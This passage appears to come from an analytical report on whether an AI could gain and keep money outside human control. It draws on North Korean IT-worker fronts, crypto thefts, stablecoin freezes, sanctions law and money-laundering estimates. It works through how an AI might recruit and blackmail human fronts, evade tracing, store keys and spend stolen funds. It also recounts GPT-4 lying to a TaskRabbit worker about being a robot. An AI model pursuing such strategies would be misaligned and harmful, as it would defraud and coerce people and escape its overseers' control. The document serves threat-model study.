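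Fronts can also steal the wages, and North Korea cannot take them to court for it. Chapman had to forfeit $284,555.92, which was more than she had charged in three years, so she would have made more by keeping that money and quitting. Fronts have less reason to steal if the work seems likely to go on for years, or if they are afraid of the other side. In an October 2026 notice that Greig describes, the FBI warned that North Koreans had hired people in the United States to go to laptop farmers' homes and intimidate them. How often fronts steal is not public.

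Helpers might inform on the principal because the authorities can offer them more money. In April 2026 the State Department offered up to $5 million for information about the financing of such schemes, more than seven times what the six helpers in the Wang case had received in total. But recruiters often pose as Chinese nationals who need a temporary presence in the United States, or as people displaced by the war in Ukraine, and a helper who believed such a story would have little reason to inform and little to tell.

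The schemes leave records that make the front easier to trace than the principal. Chapman attached notes to the laptops listing the company and identity for each. Employers reported the wages to the tax authorities under the names of real Americans, some of whom then appeared to owe tax on money they had never received. When the Wangs were going to prison, eight other defendants in their case were still at large.

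The arrest of one helper can disrupt many workers. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian identity broker, had supported at least 300 North Korean workers before Polish authorities arrested him in 2024, and some of them soon lost jobs at American companies. He later received 60 months in prison and agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

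Most of the money was already gone, though. Of more than $5 million, the American government had collected $400,000 in forfeiture from the Wangs by April 2026, and the 29 bank accounts it had seized held only tens of thousands of dollars. The fronts, rather than the principal, bear much of the risk. Audricus Phagnasay earned at least $3,450 and had to forfeit $681,926, almost 200 times as much. The forfeiture orders against him and the two other men total about $1.28 million, so the judge seems to have held each of them responsible for all the wages earned in his name.

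This is awkward for the claim that an AI could not keep what it gets. Enforcement has made fronts more expensive and probably scarcer, but the governments behind IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) still described workers who were expanding their activities globally. (North Korea rejected the alert, and RTHK (2026) quotes its spokesperson as calling American talk of cyber threats "illogical".)

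### Which of these costs an AI would share

An AI would also have to pay its fronts, and at these rates it could easily afford to. Finding enough of them would be harder. Chapman's operation brought in about $5.7 million a year, so a principal would need about 140 helpers like her to earn $800 million a year. But hers was one of the largest schemes prosecutors have charged. The six helpers in the Wang case each brought in roughly $240,000 a year, and at that rate the principal would need more than 3,000.

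An AI's clearest advantage would be in managing thousands of helpers. Kejia Wang supervised at least five people. An AI system running in many copies could talk to every front daily, remember what each had been told, and notice a missing payment within minutes. North Korea also has to watch its own programmers, and posts security officers with some teams abroad to deter defections. Copies of an AI might not need guarding, as long as they all kept the same goals.

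An AI that notices a theft would still have to get the money back, however, and it cannot visit a front or send a relative to do so. Personal ties matter even in a scheme run mostly over the internet. Kejia Wang travelled to China twice to meet his contacts, who included a former classmate. An AI would have to rely more on the promise of future pay and on keeping only small sums with each person. It could still threaten people, by blackmailing them online or by hiring someone local to frighten them, as the North Koreans have, though hiring someone adds another person who might reveal the scheme.

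Spreading the money among more fronts reduces what any one of them can steal but makes exposure more likely. Suppose each front has a 1 percent chance per month of going to the police. With 100 fronts, the chance that at least one does so in a given month is 63 percent. The AI could survive this if each front knew only about their own account. But if the police could link the accounts through a shared pattern, such as similar messages or payments to the same place, a single informer might expose them all.

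Exposure would also have different consequences for an AI. North Korea's managers mostly work in countries that do not hand them over, so they can start again after losing a helper. An AI runs on computers that somebody owns, and if records linked the front to the bill for those computers, the owner could switch them off. That would be worse for the AI than anything the eight fugitives face. An AI with copies in several countries would be closer to North Korea's position.

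The income is also limited because the scheme relies on companies still paying remote programmers a human salary. As more employers openly use AI agents for the same work, they have less reason to pay $10,000 a month to an AI pretending to be a person. The North Koreans already pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do some of the work, according to Greig, so the valuable part of their business is increasingly access to the job rather than the programming.

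### AI agents that hire people

AI agents have themselves begun to recruit people. In June 2025 a group of agents in AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, organised a story reading in a San Francisco park and found a volunteer to host it. She knew the organisers were AI agents, and they did not pay her.

In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can find and pay people to run errands in the physical world. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, offered his services there and found that the jobs were largely publicity for AI start-ups. People who sign up know that an AI agent may hire them, but they may not know who owns the agent or what the errand is for.

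In 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two. It did not always tell applicants at the start that it was an AI, so some found out only during the conversation. The two it chose knew, and their legal employer was Andon Labs, which guaranteed their pay.

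The best-known case of an AI hiding what it was from a worker dates from 2023. While evaluators were testing OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight. A researcher was operating the website on the model's behalf.

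People provided the money or the accounts for all of these agents, and no public case from 2025 or 2026 appears to involve an AI that secretly hired a front with its own funds. But recruiting people does not seem to be the difficult part. Andy Ayrey held Truth Terminal's coins openly and willingly, and many of North Korea's helpers accepted a few thousand dollars from strangers they met online. A front who never meets the employer has little way to tell whether it is a foreign programmer, a criminal or an AI.

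## The Bybit theft and the Prince Group seizure

North Korea's remote programmers use other people's names because employers pay wages into bank accounts. The country's hackers bring in far more money by stealing cryptocurrency, which they can receive and keep without a bank. The two groups sometimes help each other. Fortune reports that North Koreans in IT jobs at cryptocurrency companies gained access to privileged information and caused large breaches.

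Under self-custody, the holder sends bitcoin by signing the payment with the secret key, and no firm can refuse the payment. However, the blockchain keeps a permanent public record of every transfer, including the amount, the time and both addresses. Anyone can use this record to follow stolen bitcoin, whereas investigators usually need legal powers to see a bank's records. The blockchain doesn't show who controls an address, so companies such as TRM Labs, Chainalysis and Elliptic work out which addresses have the same owner, label the ones that thieves use and warn exchanges about them.

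With self-custody, the difficulty therefore arises when the AI tries to exchange its coins for goods or ordinary money. Suppose an AI controls $10 million in stolen bitcoin and wants to rent servers from a company that accepts only dollars. A large exchange would ask for identity documents, as a bank would, and check where the coins came from. A broker who skips these checks would charge more and might keep the coins without paying. Coins that an AI had earned or received as gifts, like those in Truth Terminal's wallet, would pass the check on their history, but the AI would still need identity documents.

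### What happened to Bybit's ether

On 21 February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange. Nearly all of it was ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum network, or tokens that represent ether. Bybit kept these coins in a wallet from which transfers needed several employees' approval. According to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026), the hackers had compromised the software the employees used to sign transactions. The employees thought they were approving a routine transfer.

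Within a week the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking operation, for the theft. TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack* (2025) estimates that North Korea stole about $800 million in all of 2024. It took nearly twice that amount from Bybit in one day.

By 4 March, eleven days after the theft, the thieves had turned 83 percent of the ether into bitcoin and spread it over 6,954 wallets, which held 1.71 bitcoin each on average. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, published these figures along with estimates of how much of the money investigators could still trace. ForkLog (2025) and Digital Money Box's *Bybit* reproduce his updates.

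| Date in 2025 | Still traceable | Lost from view | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March | 88.87% | 7.59% | 3.54% |
| 21 April | 68.57% | 27.59% | 3.84% |

The untraceable share fell in mid-March, probably because investigators had managed to trace some coins again, then rose sharply. In April, Zhou said that most of the untraceable money had gone through mixers, which blend many users' coins to make their ownership hard to trace, and had later reached brokers and person-to-person markets, according to ForkLog.

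Later figures show that more of the Bybit money could no longer be traced. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* puts the untraceable amount at more than $868 million, based on a website where Bybit offers rewards for help in finding the coins. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that the amount had passed $1 billion by September 2025, which would be about 70 percent of the total stolen.

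The public record did little to get the money back. On 20 March investigators could trace almost 89 percent of the coins, but companies had frozen less than 4 percent, or roughly $50 million. An investigator can follow a coin using only the public record, but stopping it requires a company that can freeze it and is willing to do so before the thief moves it again. Some of the $1 billion may still be unspent, held in wallets that investigators have not connected to the theft until the thief finds a buyer.

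North Korea also has help that a newcomer would lack. Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft* reports TRM's finding that the hackers rely on a network of underground Chinese brokers to exchange coins for ordinary money. These brokers have dealt with North Korea for years and have reason to expect more business from it. An AI approaching them for the first time would have no such relationship, and they could rob it with little fear of retaliation.

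### How Chen Zhi's bitcoin ended up with the US government

In October 2025 the United States announced that it had custody of a much larger sum, 127,271 bitcoin then worth about $15 billion. The Justice Department charged Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with running compounds where captive workers befriended victims around the world online and persuaded them to put money into fake investments. On the same day, prosecutors filed a civil forfeiture complaint against the bitcoin, which they described as the proceeds and tools of Chen's crimes. Baker McKenzie (2025) calls it the largest forfeiture action in the department's history. Three months earlier, the law firm had reported a record $225 million cryptocurrency seizure by the Secret Service.

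Chen had kept the coins in self-custody. CryptoPotato's *US Seeks Forfeiture of $14.2B Bitcoin Linked to Pig-Butchering Kingpin Chen Zhi* connects them to LuBian, a bitcoin mining business that became one of the world's largest in 2020. Prosecutors allege that Chen put the proceeds of fraud into mining, which produces new coins with no criminal history.

Chen lost control of the coins within a year. Arkham, a blockchain data company, reported in August 2025 that somebody had emptied most of LuBian's wallets on 28 December 2020, taking bitcoin then worth about $3.5 billion. LuBian then sent more than 1,500 tiny payments to the new addresses, with messages asking for the coins back. The coins hardly moved until mid-2024, when they went to addresses that Arkham later labelled as the US government's.

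| Date | Approximate value of the 127,271 bitcoin |
|---|---|
| December 2020, when Chen lost them | $3.5 billion |
| Mid-2024, when they moved again | $8 billion |
| October 2025, when prosecutors filed the complaint | $15 billion |
| November 2026 | $9.7 billion |

The fortune more than quadrupled in under five years while nobody did anything with it, and then lost about a third of its value.

A bad random number generator probably caused the loss. A bitcoin key is a number with about 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many for any computer to try. LuBian's software apparently generated its keys from only 2³² possible starting values, or about 4.3 billion. A computer that tests a million of them per second would try them all in about 72 minutes.

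It is unclear who carried out the 2020 theft. The Justice Department has not publicly explained how it got the keys. In November 2025 a Chinese government cybersecurity agency accused the United States of carrying out the theft. An ordinary thief may instead have taken the coins, and American investigators may later have caught the thief or found the weakness the thief had used.

Chen disputes the forfeiture as well. MDF Law's *Prince Group and Chen Zhi's $15 Billion Bitcoin Seizure Under Fire* (2026) describes a motion that Chen's lawyers filed on 10 March 2026. They argue that the government misidentified images, left evidence unexplained and has major gaps in its account of how it obtained the bitcoin. By then Cambodia had arrested Chen and handed him over to China. Chen can contest the case even from foreign custody, which an AI could not do.

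The seizure is weaker evidence that AIs could not keep money than its size suggests, because a capable AI would know how to generate a key that is hard to guess. However, a person like Chen can memorise a recovery phrase or hide it on paper, while an AI has to store the key on a computer, whose owner may be able to copy it. The AI could encrypt the key or split it among several machines, but it would still need to decrypt or reassemble it somewhere each time it made a payment.

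### How companies freeze stablecoins

The company that issues a stablecoin controls the program that records how much each address holds. The company can add an address to a blocklist, and the program will then reject any transfer from that address. The holder still has the secret key but can no longer use it to move the coins.

The two largest issuers of dollar stablecoins are Tether (USDT) and Circle (USDC). Tether said in February 2026 that it had frozen about $4.2 billion in total. AMLBot, a company that sells compliance software, counted about $3.3 billion of Tether freezes from 2023 to 2025, against $109 million for Circle.

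The largest cryptocurrency theft on record took place on 29 October 2026. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) describes how an attacker emptied wallets on ten blockchains at Binance, the world's biggest exchange. The attacker took most of the money in about 20 minutes. Tether froze 971 million USDT in the main receiving wallet 37 minutes after the main sweep. Three minutes later, Circle froze 823 million USDC, more than seven times as much as it had frozen in the previous three years.

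By half past midnight, companies had frozen about $2.7 billion, or 42 percent of the stolen funds, compared with 3 or 4 percent in the Bybit theft. Novaknown attributes the difference to the kind of coin rather than to a better response. Bybit had lost mostly ether, which has no issuer to freeze it, while a large part of Binance's loss was in stablecoins. Ripple, which issues a dollar coin, froze $40.5 million of it but could not freeze $296 million in XRP, a cryptocurrency associated with the company. This explanation is convincing, although the companies probably also reacted faster after their experience with Bybit.

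TRM and Chainalysis attributed the theft to TraderTraitor. The Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) adds that Binance named no culprit and North Korea denied involvement. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports that Elliptic traced more than 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets and found no evidence that AI agents had made the decisions.

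The attacker took losses to get rid of coins that a company could freeze. Chainalysis found that the attacker exchanged $325 million of stablecoins for ether worth $285 million, a loss of 12 percent. Bitquery, another data company, put the attacker's total losses from bad prices at $119 million, less than 2 percent of the amount stolen.

### From a freeze to a forfeiture

Freezing stolen coins does not return them to their owners. The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), a press release of 23 November, says that the government had helped in "the freezing, seizing, and/or the return" of more than $2.9 billion from the Binance theft. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) criticises this figure because the department does not give separate amounts for what was frozen, seized and returned.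 Prosecutors are now seeking forfeiture of about $1.17 billion, which is part of the money that companies had already frozen.

The case also shows how a government can take stablecoins without the holder's key. Under an agreement described by Bureaucracy Times, an issuer would create replacement tokens if the prosecutors win. The attacker's original coins would stay where they are but become worthless. Self-custody therefore offers very little protection to an AI that saves in stablecoins.

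The GENIUS Act will make part of this practice a legal duty. Tether and Circle already freeze coins without it, so the act will mainly affect issuers that might have refused. American exchanges also may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin unless the issuer can obey lawful orders to freeze coins and does so. An issuer could still ignore American orders and sell its coin elsewhere, but fewer businesses would accept the coin, which would make it less useful to an AI. The act does not give anyone the power to freeze bitcoin or ether.

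### Exchanges and sanctions

Bitcoin and ether are easier to stop once they reach an exchange, because the exchange controls the coins in its customers' accounts, unlike coins in self-custody. It can lock them and ask the customer for an explanation. After the Bybit theft, the FBI published a list of addresses and asked exchanges and other services to block transactions with them. Ari Redbord of TRM told an interviewer that recovering more of the money stolen from Binance would depend on finding it at exchanges in time (EconoTimes, *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds*, 2026).

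These checks work only at exchanges that carry them out. One small exchange, eXch, refused to block the Bybit thieves' coins. The thieves had already used it by the time it announced its closure a few weeks later and German police seized its servers and €34 million in cryptocurrency.

Sanctions deter others from dealing with the coins. The US Treasury can put a blockchain address on its sanctions list, as well as a person or a company, and Americans must then stop doing business with the listed party. Foreign firms often comply too, to keep their access to American banks. The network does not enforce the list, so a listed address can still send coins to anyone who will accept them.

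In November 2024, a federal appeals court decided in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the sanctions power did not extend to the Tornado Cash smart contracts that its developers had given up the power to change or delete. Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain, and they form the core of Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum. The Treasury had placed Tornado Cash under sanctions in 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million, and six users sued.

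The court's reasoning ran as follows.

1. The statute lets the government block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.
2. Property, in the ordinary sense, is something that a person can own, and an owner can keep others from using it.
3. Nobody can keep anyone from using these programs. Even after the sanctions, North Korean hackers could still use them.
4. The programs are therefore not property, and the Treasury had no power to block them under this statute.

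The judges acknowledged that criminals misuse such software but held that updating the law was up to Congress. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025.

The ruling protects only the program. It doesn't protect the coins that people send through it, which someone can own and the state can forfeit, or the people behind the software. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, a Tornado Cash developer, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business.

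The ruling could still matter for an AI with no human behind it. The sanctions statute requires that a foreign country or national have an interest in the property. If an AI controlled a wallet for its own purposes, the Treasury might be unable to name any such country or person. No court has had to decide this. The government could probably avoid this problem if the coins were stolen, because the victim would still own them, but it would have more difficulty if the AI had earned them.

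Some blockchains have their own emergency powers. Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, has a committee called the Security Council, which took about $30 million out of the Binance attacker's wallet without the attacker's signature. Bitcoin has no such committee. Ethereum's users agreed to undo a large theft in 2016, when the network was a year old, but did not do so for Bybit.

### What the Binance attacker still holds

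TRM estimated on the night of the theft that the attacker still had more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, together worth about $2.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports that the stolen bitcoin and most of the ether had not moved by 7 November. The Bybit thieves had converted most of what they stole to bitcoin in a similar length of time.

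Two weeks later the attacker had sent bitcoin worth $149 million into coinjoins, a form of mixing in which several people combine their payments in one transaction. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that, according to Elliptic, $2.85 billion was frozen as of 22 November and another $2.35 billion was in wallets linked to the attack. The attacker therefore controlled billions of dollars but had probably turned only a small part of the money into anything useful. It is too early to know how much the attacker will eventually spend, because much of the Bybit money also remained visible for months before it disappeared.

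### Yearly totals

Most estimates of cryptocurrency crime come from companies that sell tracing services, and these companies benefit if the subject seems important. They also disagree about which thefts to include and whom to blame.

| Measure | Total | Compiled by |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen in hacks, 2025 | over $2.7 billion | TRM Labs |
| Stolen, 2025 | about $3.4 billion | Chainalysis |
| Stolen by North Korea, 2025 | about $2 billion | Chainalysis |
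| Stolen by North Korea, 2026, including Binance | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |
| Received by illicit addresses, 2025 | at least $154 billion | Chainalysis |
| Illicit cryptocurrency volume, 2025 | about $158 billion | TRM Labs |

TRM Labs estimates that North Korea has stolen $12.8 billion since 2017, more than half of it in 2026. A few attacks account for most of the money. The Bybit theft made up over half of TRM's total for 2025. TRM found that two attacks caused 76 percent of all losses from hacks in the first four months of 2026, and a later attack on Binance was much larger than either. An AI that was good at breaking into computers could make more from one successful attack on a large exchange than most criminal groups ever earn.

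The totals for illicit cryptocurrency are much larger because they count everything that flows into addresses linked to crime or sanctions, including payments between criminals, so they can count the same dollar several times. Chainalysis attributes most of the increase in 2025 to sanctioned parties, and about $93 billion passed through a single token tied to the Russian rouble. The totals show that a large amount of business continues in cryptocurrency despite the rules, but they do not measure how much any one criminal could keep. They are also smaller than most estimates of all the money criminals launder.

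### What an AI could hold and what it could spend

An AI could hold billions of dollars in bitcoin or ether for years without a bank's approval, provided it generated the key properly and nobody copied it. Stablecoins would be safe only until their issuer connected them with a crime, which took Tether and Circle about 40 minutes in October 2026.

The AI could immediately spend money on things for sale on a blockchain, such as other coins, loans and transaction fees, but these would not help it much in the physical world. It could also buy from anyone who takes cryptocurrency directly, including some web hosts, freelancers and sellers of software or stolen data. Many of them ask few questions about small sums, so the AI could probably pay for ordinary servers and for dozens or hundreds of helpers, such as the fronts who work for North Korea. Anyone who accepted the coins would then also face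 the problem of turning them into dollars.

Large purchases are much harder. If advanced AI chips rent for $3 an hour each, a thousand would cost about $26 million a year. The few companies able to supply that many normally want a contract, a named customer and payment through a bank. Buying land, factories or laboratory equipment is difficult for the same reasons, and land also needs a legally recognised owner. The AI would have to buy through a company or a human front and explain where the money came from. If the coins were stolen, anyone could check that explanation against the public record.

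Where the money came from may therefore matter more than the amount. An AI with $20 million in honest earnings and a human willing to hold them could use an ordinary exchange and spend nearly all of it, while an AI with $2 billion from a famous theft could at first spend only what it could sell to people who didn't check the source or didn't care. North Korea has sold a great deal this way, but it is a state with established brokers and can wait for years, whereas an AI can wait only as long as somebody keeps paying for the computers it runs on.

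## How large the world's illicit money is

The $7.4 billion in cryptocurrency that North Korea stole in 2026 is a small part of the world's criminal income. The most widely quoted estimate of the total comes from *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). It estimates that criminals laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7 percent of world output, and that governments seized less than 1 percent of it. At face value, these figures weaken the argument that an AI cannot get rich, because they suggest that it would have a huge pool of illicit money to draw on and little risk of having its share seized.

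### How UNODC built its estimate

Laundering means disguising the criminal origin of money, usually by passing it through banks or businesses. Nobody can observe the total directly, so UNODC averaged the results of four groups of older estimates.

| Group of estimates | Money laundered, as a share of world output |
|---|---|
| The Financial Action Task Force's method, with newer drug data | 2.4% |
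| National estimates for six rich countries, extended to the world | 2.5% |
| Raymond Baker's estimate of "dirty money" crossing borders | 3.6% |
| Ten other estimates of criminal income | 2.5% |

The average is 2.75 percent, which UNODC gives as 2.7.

The Task Force's method starts from drug sales, which UNODC put at $322 billion in 2003. It assumes that criminals launder about 70 percent of this, or roughly $220 billion, and that drugs account for a quarter of all laundered money. Multiplying by four gives $880 billion. The result depends heavily on the share assumed for drugs. In American figures for 1990, which UNODC also cites, drugs made up almost half of criminal income, excluding tax evasion. If drugs accounted for half of laundered money, the total would fall to $440 billion, or 1.2 percent of world output.

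Criminal income averaged 2.5 percent of output in the six rich countries, with 7.7 percent in Italy and 1.2 to 2.3 percent in the other five. UNODC multiplied the average by 1.4, because crime seems to be larger relative to the economy in poorer countries, and again assumed that criminals launder 70 percent of their income. It took the factor of 1.4 from Baker's work, so the four groups are not independent.

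Baker founded Global Financial Integrity, a group that campaigns for financial transparency. About two thirds of his total comes from commercial practices such as putting false prices on traded goods, mostly to avoid tax. Counting only the criminal part would reduce his figure from 3.6 to 1.2 percent and UNODC's average to about 2.1 percent.

The seizure rate is even rougher, because it compares seizures in some countries with laundering in all of them. The US State Department found about $3.1 billion of seizures in 38 of the 62 countries it looked at, more than 80 percent of it in North America. UNODC divided this by $1.6 trillion and got 0.2 percent.

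### Critics and later estimates

Peter Reuter, an economist who studies drug markets, worked on the Task Force's 1996–2000 attempt to produce a better estimate, which failed for lack of data. *Are Dark Number Estimates of Crime Feasible and Useful?* (Ferwerda, 2023) quotes his later view that knowing the total "serves no important policy purpose" and that no method could produce credible numbers. Department of Justice Canada's *Expert Panel on Emerging Crimes* records the criminologist Petrus van Duyne's suggestion that a company whose accounts were as inaccurate as the Task Force's figures would soon get a visit from the Serious Fraud Office.

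Ferwerda defends trying to estimate the scale of money laundering, noting that unemployment was also hard to measure at first and that economists needed about half a century to agree on a method. But Ferwerda accepts that current estimates give only a rough idea of how much money is laundered and cannot be used to test reliably whether the controls work. That seems right, since the evidence shows that criminals make hundreds of billions or a few trillion dollars a year but is not precise enough to choose between $2 trillion and $4 trillion.

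Later estimates are mostly higher. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes Ronald Pol's figure of $3 trillion in criminal money a year, of which the authorities intercept about $3 billion, or 0.1 percent. Pol's rate is half of UNODC's because his total is almost twice as large and the amount seized is about the same. Harian Jogja's *Ekonomi Ilegal Capai US$6 Triliun, Lampaui PDB Negara G7* (2026) reports an estimate of $6 trillion for the world's illegal economy in 2025. Illegal economies can include much more than laundered money, so the higher figure does not necessarily mean that laundering has nearly quadrupled since 2009.

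Some estimates come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software for detecting financial crime, put illicit funds at $3.1 trillion in 2023. The consulting firm Celent estimated around $0.9 trillion a year in the early 2000s, and UNODC notes that the purpose was to alert financial firms to the training, software and hardware they might need. Only about $0.2 trillion of Celent's total was related to crime. A commercial interest does not necessarily make an estimate wrong, and Nasdaq Verafin's is close to Pol's.

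### From the world total to one actor's savings

World output in 2026 is roughly $120 trillion. If UNODC's percentages still hold, crime brings in about $4.3 trillion a year and criminals launder about $3.2 trillion. An AI could accumulate only a tiny fraction of this criminal money.

An AI would have to compete with other fraudsters, smugglers and thieves. North Korea has thousands of trained people and the protection of a state, and the $7.4 billion it stole in 2026 was about 0.17 percent of the world's $4.3 trillion in illicit money. An AI that took 0.1 percent would already be among the most successful criminals in the world.

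Criminals also have costs. UNODC estimated that cocaine users paid $85 billion in 2009, and it counted $84 billion of this as gross profit because production cost only about $1 billion. Traffickers still had to pay couriers, guards and corrupt officials out of the $84 billion. Many street dealers then spend most of what they have left on rent and food. In UNODC's model, 92 percent of wholesale gross profits were available for laundering, but only 46 percent of retail gross profits were.

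Some totals count the same money more than once. In 2003, wholesalers paid producers $13 billion for drugs, dealers bought those drugs for $94 billion, and users paid $322 billion for them. Adding the three sums gives $429 billion. UNODC avoids this double counting by using only the retail value. The risk is greater for estimates that add up transfers, because $10 million that passes through five shell companies can appear as $50 million. The yearly totals for illicit cryptocurrency have this problem.

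The $3.2 trillion is a yearly flow, while the wealth of governments, companies and households has built up over decades. Household wealth alone is roughly $500 trillion worldwide. Criminals spend much of what they make, so comparing a year of criminal income with a year of output is a poor way to estimate how much they own.

An AI that took 0.1 percent of the world's criminal income would receive $4.3 billion a year. If it paid 60 percent of this to suppliers, human fronts and launderers, it would save $1.7 billion a year. After five years it would have $8.6 billion, if nobody froze any of it. That is less than 0.002 percent of the world's household wealth, though it would still make the AI very rich by the standards of individual criminals.

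### Thefts, data centres and technology companies

The table compares some lawful sums with the largest known theft and the largest alleged criminal fortune that a government has taken into custody. The shares assume world output of $120 trillion.

| Item | Amount | Share of one year's world output |
|---|---|---|
| Theft from Binance, October 2026 | $6.36 billion | 0.005% |
| Bitcoin linked to Chen Zhi, at its October 2025 value | $15 billion | 0.013% |
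| One-gigawatt AI data centre | $20–47 billion | 0.02–0.04% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, July 2026 | $100 billion | 0.08% |
| Capital spending planned by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 | about $650 billion | 0.5% |
| Money laundered in a year, using UNODC's percentage | $3.2 trillion | 2.7% |
| World household wealth | about $500 trillion | over 400% |

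The range for the data centre comes from the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026), who lists deals by OpenAI for more than 30 gigawatts of capacity at $1.4 trillion, or about $47 billion per gigawatt, and says the company hopes to cut this to $20 billion. Even if the Binance attacker could spend every stolen dollar, the money would pay for between 14 and 32 percent of a one-gigawatt site. Chen's bitcoin would have covered between 32 and 75 percent at its October 2025 value. The $3.2 trillion would pay for at least 68 sites, but no single person or group controls all of it.

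Large technology companies routinely make sums this large. According to danluu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Alphabet had an operating profit of $80 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, Alphabet takes about two weeks to earn as much as the Binance attacker stole, and nobody tries to freeze its accounts. The four companies' planned capital spending would use up the same amount in less than four days.

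The revenue of AI companies is a closer comparison, because customers pay it for work that AI systems do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year) at $100 billion by July 2026. Forecasters with strong track records had expected only $90 billion by the end of that year. Todd put Anthropic alone at about $65 billion by September. OpenAI's annual revenue in late 2025 was about $13 billion (Fortune, 2025).

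At $100 billion a year, the two companies take in about $8.3 billion a month, more than the largest theft on record. They spend much of this revenue on computing power and staff, and it belongs to the companies rather than their models, as one would expect from Grace's argument about AI systems without private fortunes. Still, lawful work by AI systems already brings in far more in a year than any known thief has stolen in a year. An AI seeking large sums would therefore have a reason to prefer access to lawful business over crime.

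### Are illicit gains too small to matter?

It is more useful to judge a stolen sum by what it can buy than by comparing it with world output of $120 trillion. Any theft looks trivial beside that total, but households spend most of it on housing, food and other ordinary needs, and no government could direct all of it against an AI.

The sum stolen from Binance would in principle be enough to rent a thousand advanced AI chips for more than 240 years at $3 an hour each. It would also be enough to pay thousands of human fronts at North Korea's rates. The Binance attacker has found that the practical limit is getting sellers to accept the money.

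A few billion dollars can also matter a great deal in a small economy. UNODC's model suggested that a net $6 billion or so in cocaine money flowed into the Caribbean each year, equal to 2.3 percent of the region's output. In Afghanistan, income from opiate exports equalled 46 percent of national output in 2006. UNODC warns that criminal groups can use such money to finance election campaigns and install friendlier governments. An AI with the same amount could try this too, although it would need people there whom it could trust.

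Illicit gains are therefore too small for an AI to outspend the large technology companies or a major government, but large enough to buy computing power, labour and some political influence. The claim that an AI cannot get enough money is true only if the AI needs to match its opponents' spending.

### Does a low seizure rate mean weak controls?

UNODC suggests that the controls may not be working properly. Police and customs officers seize more than 20 percent of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40 percent of its cocaine, but only around 0.2 percent of laundered money. Missing data cannot explain all of this gap. Seizures of money in North America came to at least $2.5 billion, which would still be less than 1 percent of UNODC's tentative estimate of $300 billion in criminal income in the United States alone in 2010.

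Pol estimates that anti-money-laundering controls cost banks and other businesses more than $300 billion a year, about a hundred times what the authorities recover. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, also call the American system expensive and apparently far from effective, though they acknowledge that its effectiveness is hard to measure.

Seizures count only money that criminals have already made, so they don't show how much crime the rules prevent. Ferwerda gives the example of a police officer who stands on a street corner for 40 years without catching anyone. The officer may have wasted those years or kept every criminal away. Researchers could find out by comparing days with and without the officer, but nobody has done anything comparable for the worldwide anti-laundering rules. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), which presents the findings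 of a summit of banks, authorities and other groups that fight financial crime, says the rules' preventive effect "goes unmeasured".

Controls can also cost criminals money without any seizure. If launderers charged a hypothetical average of 10 percent, criminals would pay $320 billion to launder $3.2 trillion, while seizures at 0.2 percent would take only $6.4 billion. The Binance attacker took losses to avoid a freeze, and UNODC observes that people who invest criminal money accept low returns to hide where it came from.

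The average rate also doesn't give the risk for a particular AI. Most illicit money comes from drug sales, frauds and other crimes that are individually small, and the police never learn of many of them. A spectacular theft, however, attracts investigators within hours. Even in the Bybit theft, companies froze a much larger share than 0.2 percent, although frozen money has not yet been seized. An AI that ran thousands of small frauds through separate accounts might face a risk close to the average, as long as investigators did not connect the frauds.

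The low seizure rate is good evidence against the claim that an AI could never keep illicit money, because most human criminals evidently keep or spend theirs. But it is little help in judging whether an AI could open the accounts it would need. A bank that turns away a customer without a passport seizes nothing, so even a perfect identity check would not raise the seizure rate.

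## Shops and trading accounts run by AI

Banks and courts would have little reason to freeze money that an AI earned lawfully. Since 2025, companies have let AI agents run real shops and trade with real money. The agents often lacked the skill to make a profit, though their skill is improving quickly. They also had no legal standing to keep a profit, because a human or a company owned every account, and their legal standing has not changed.

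### Project Vend

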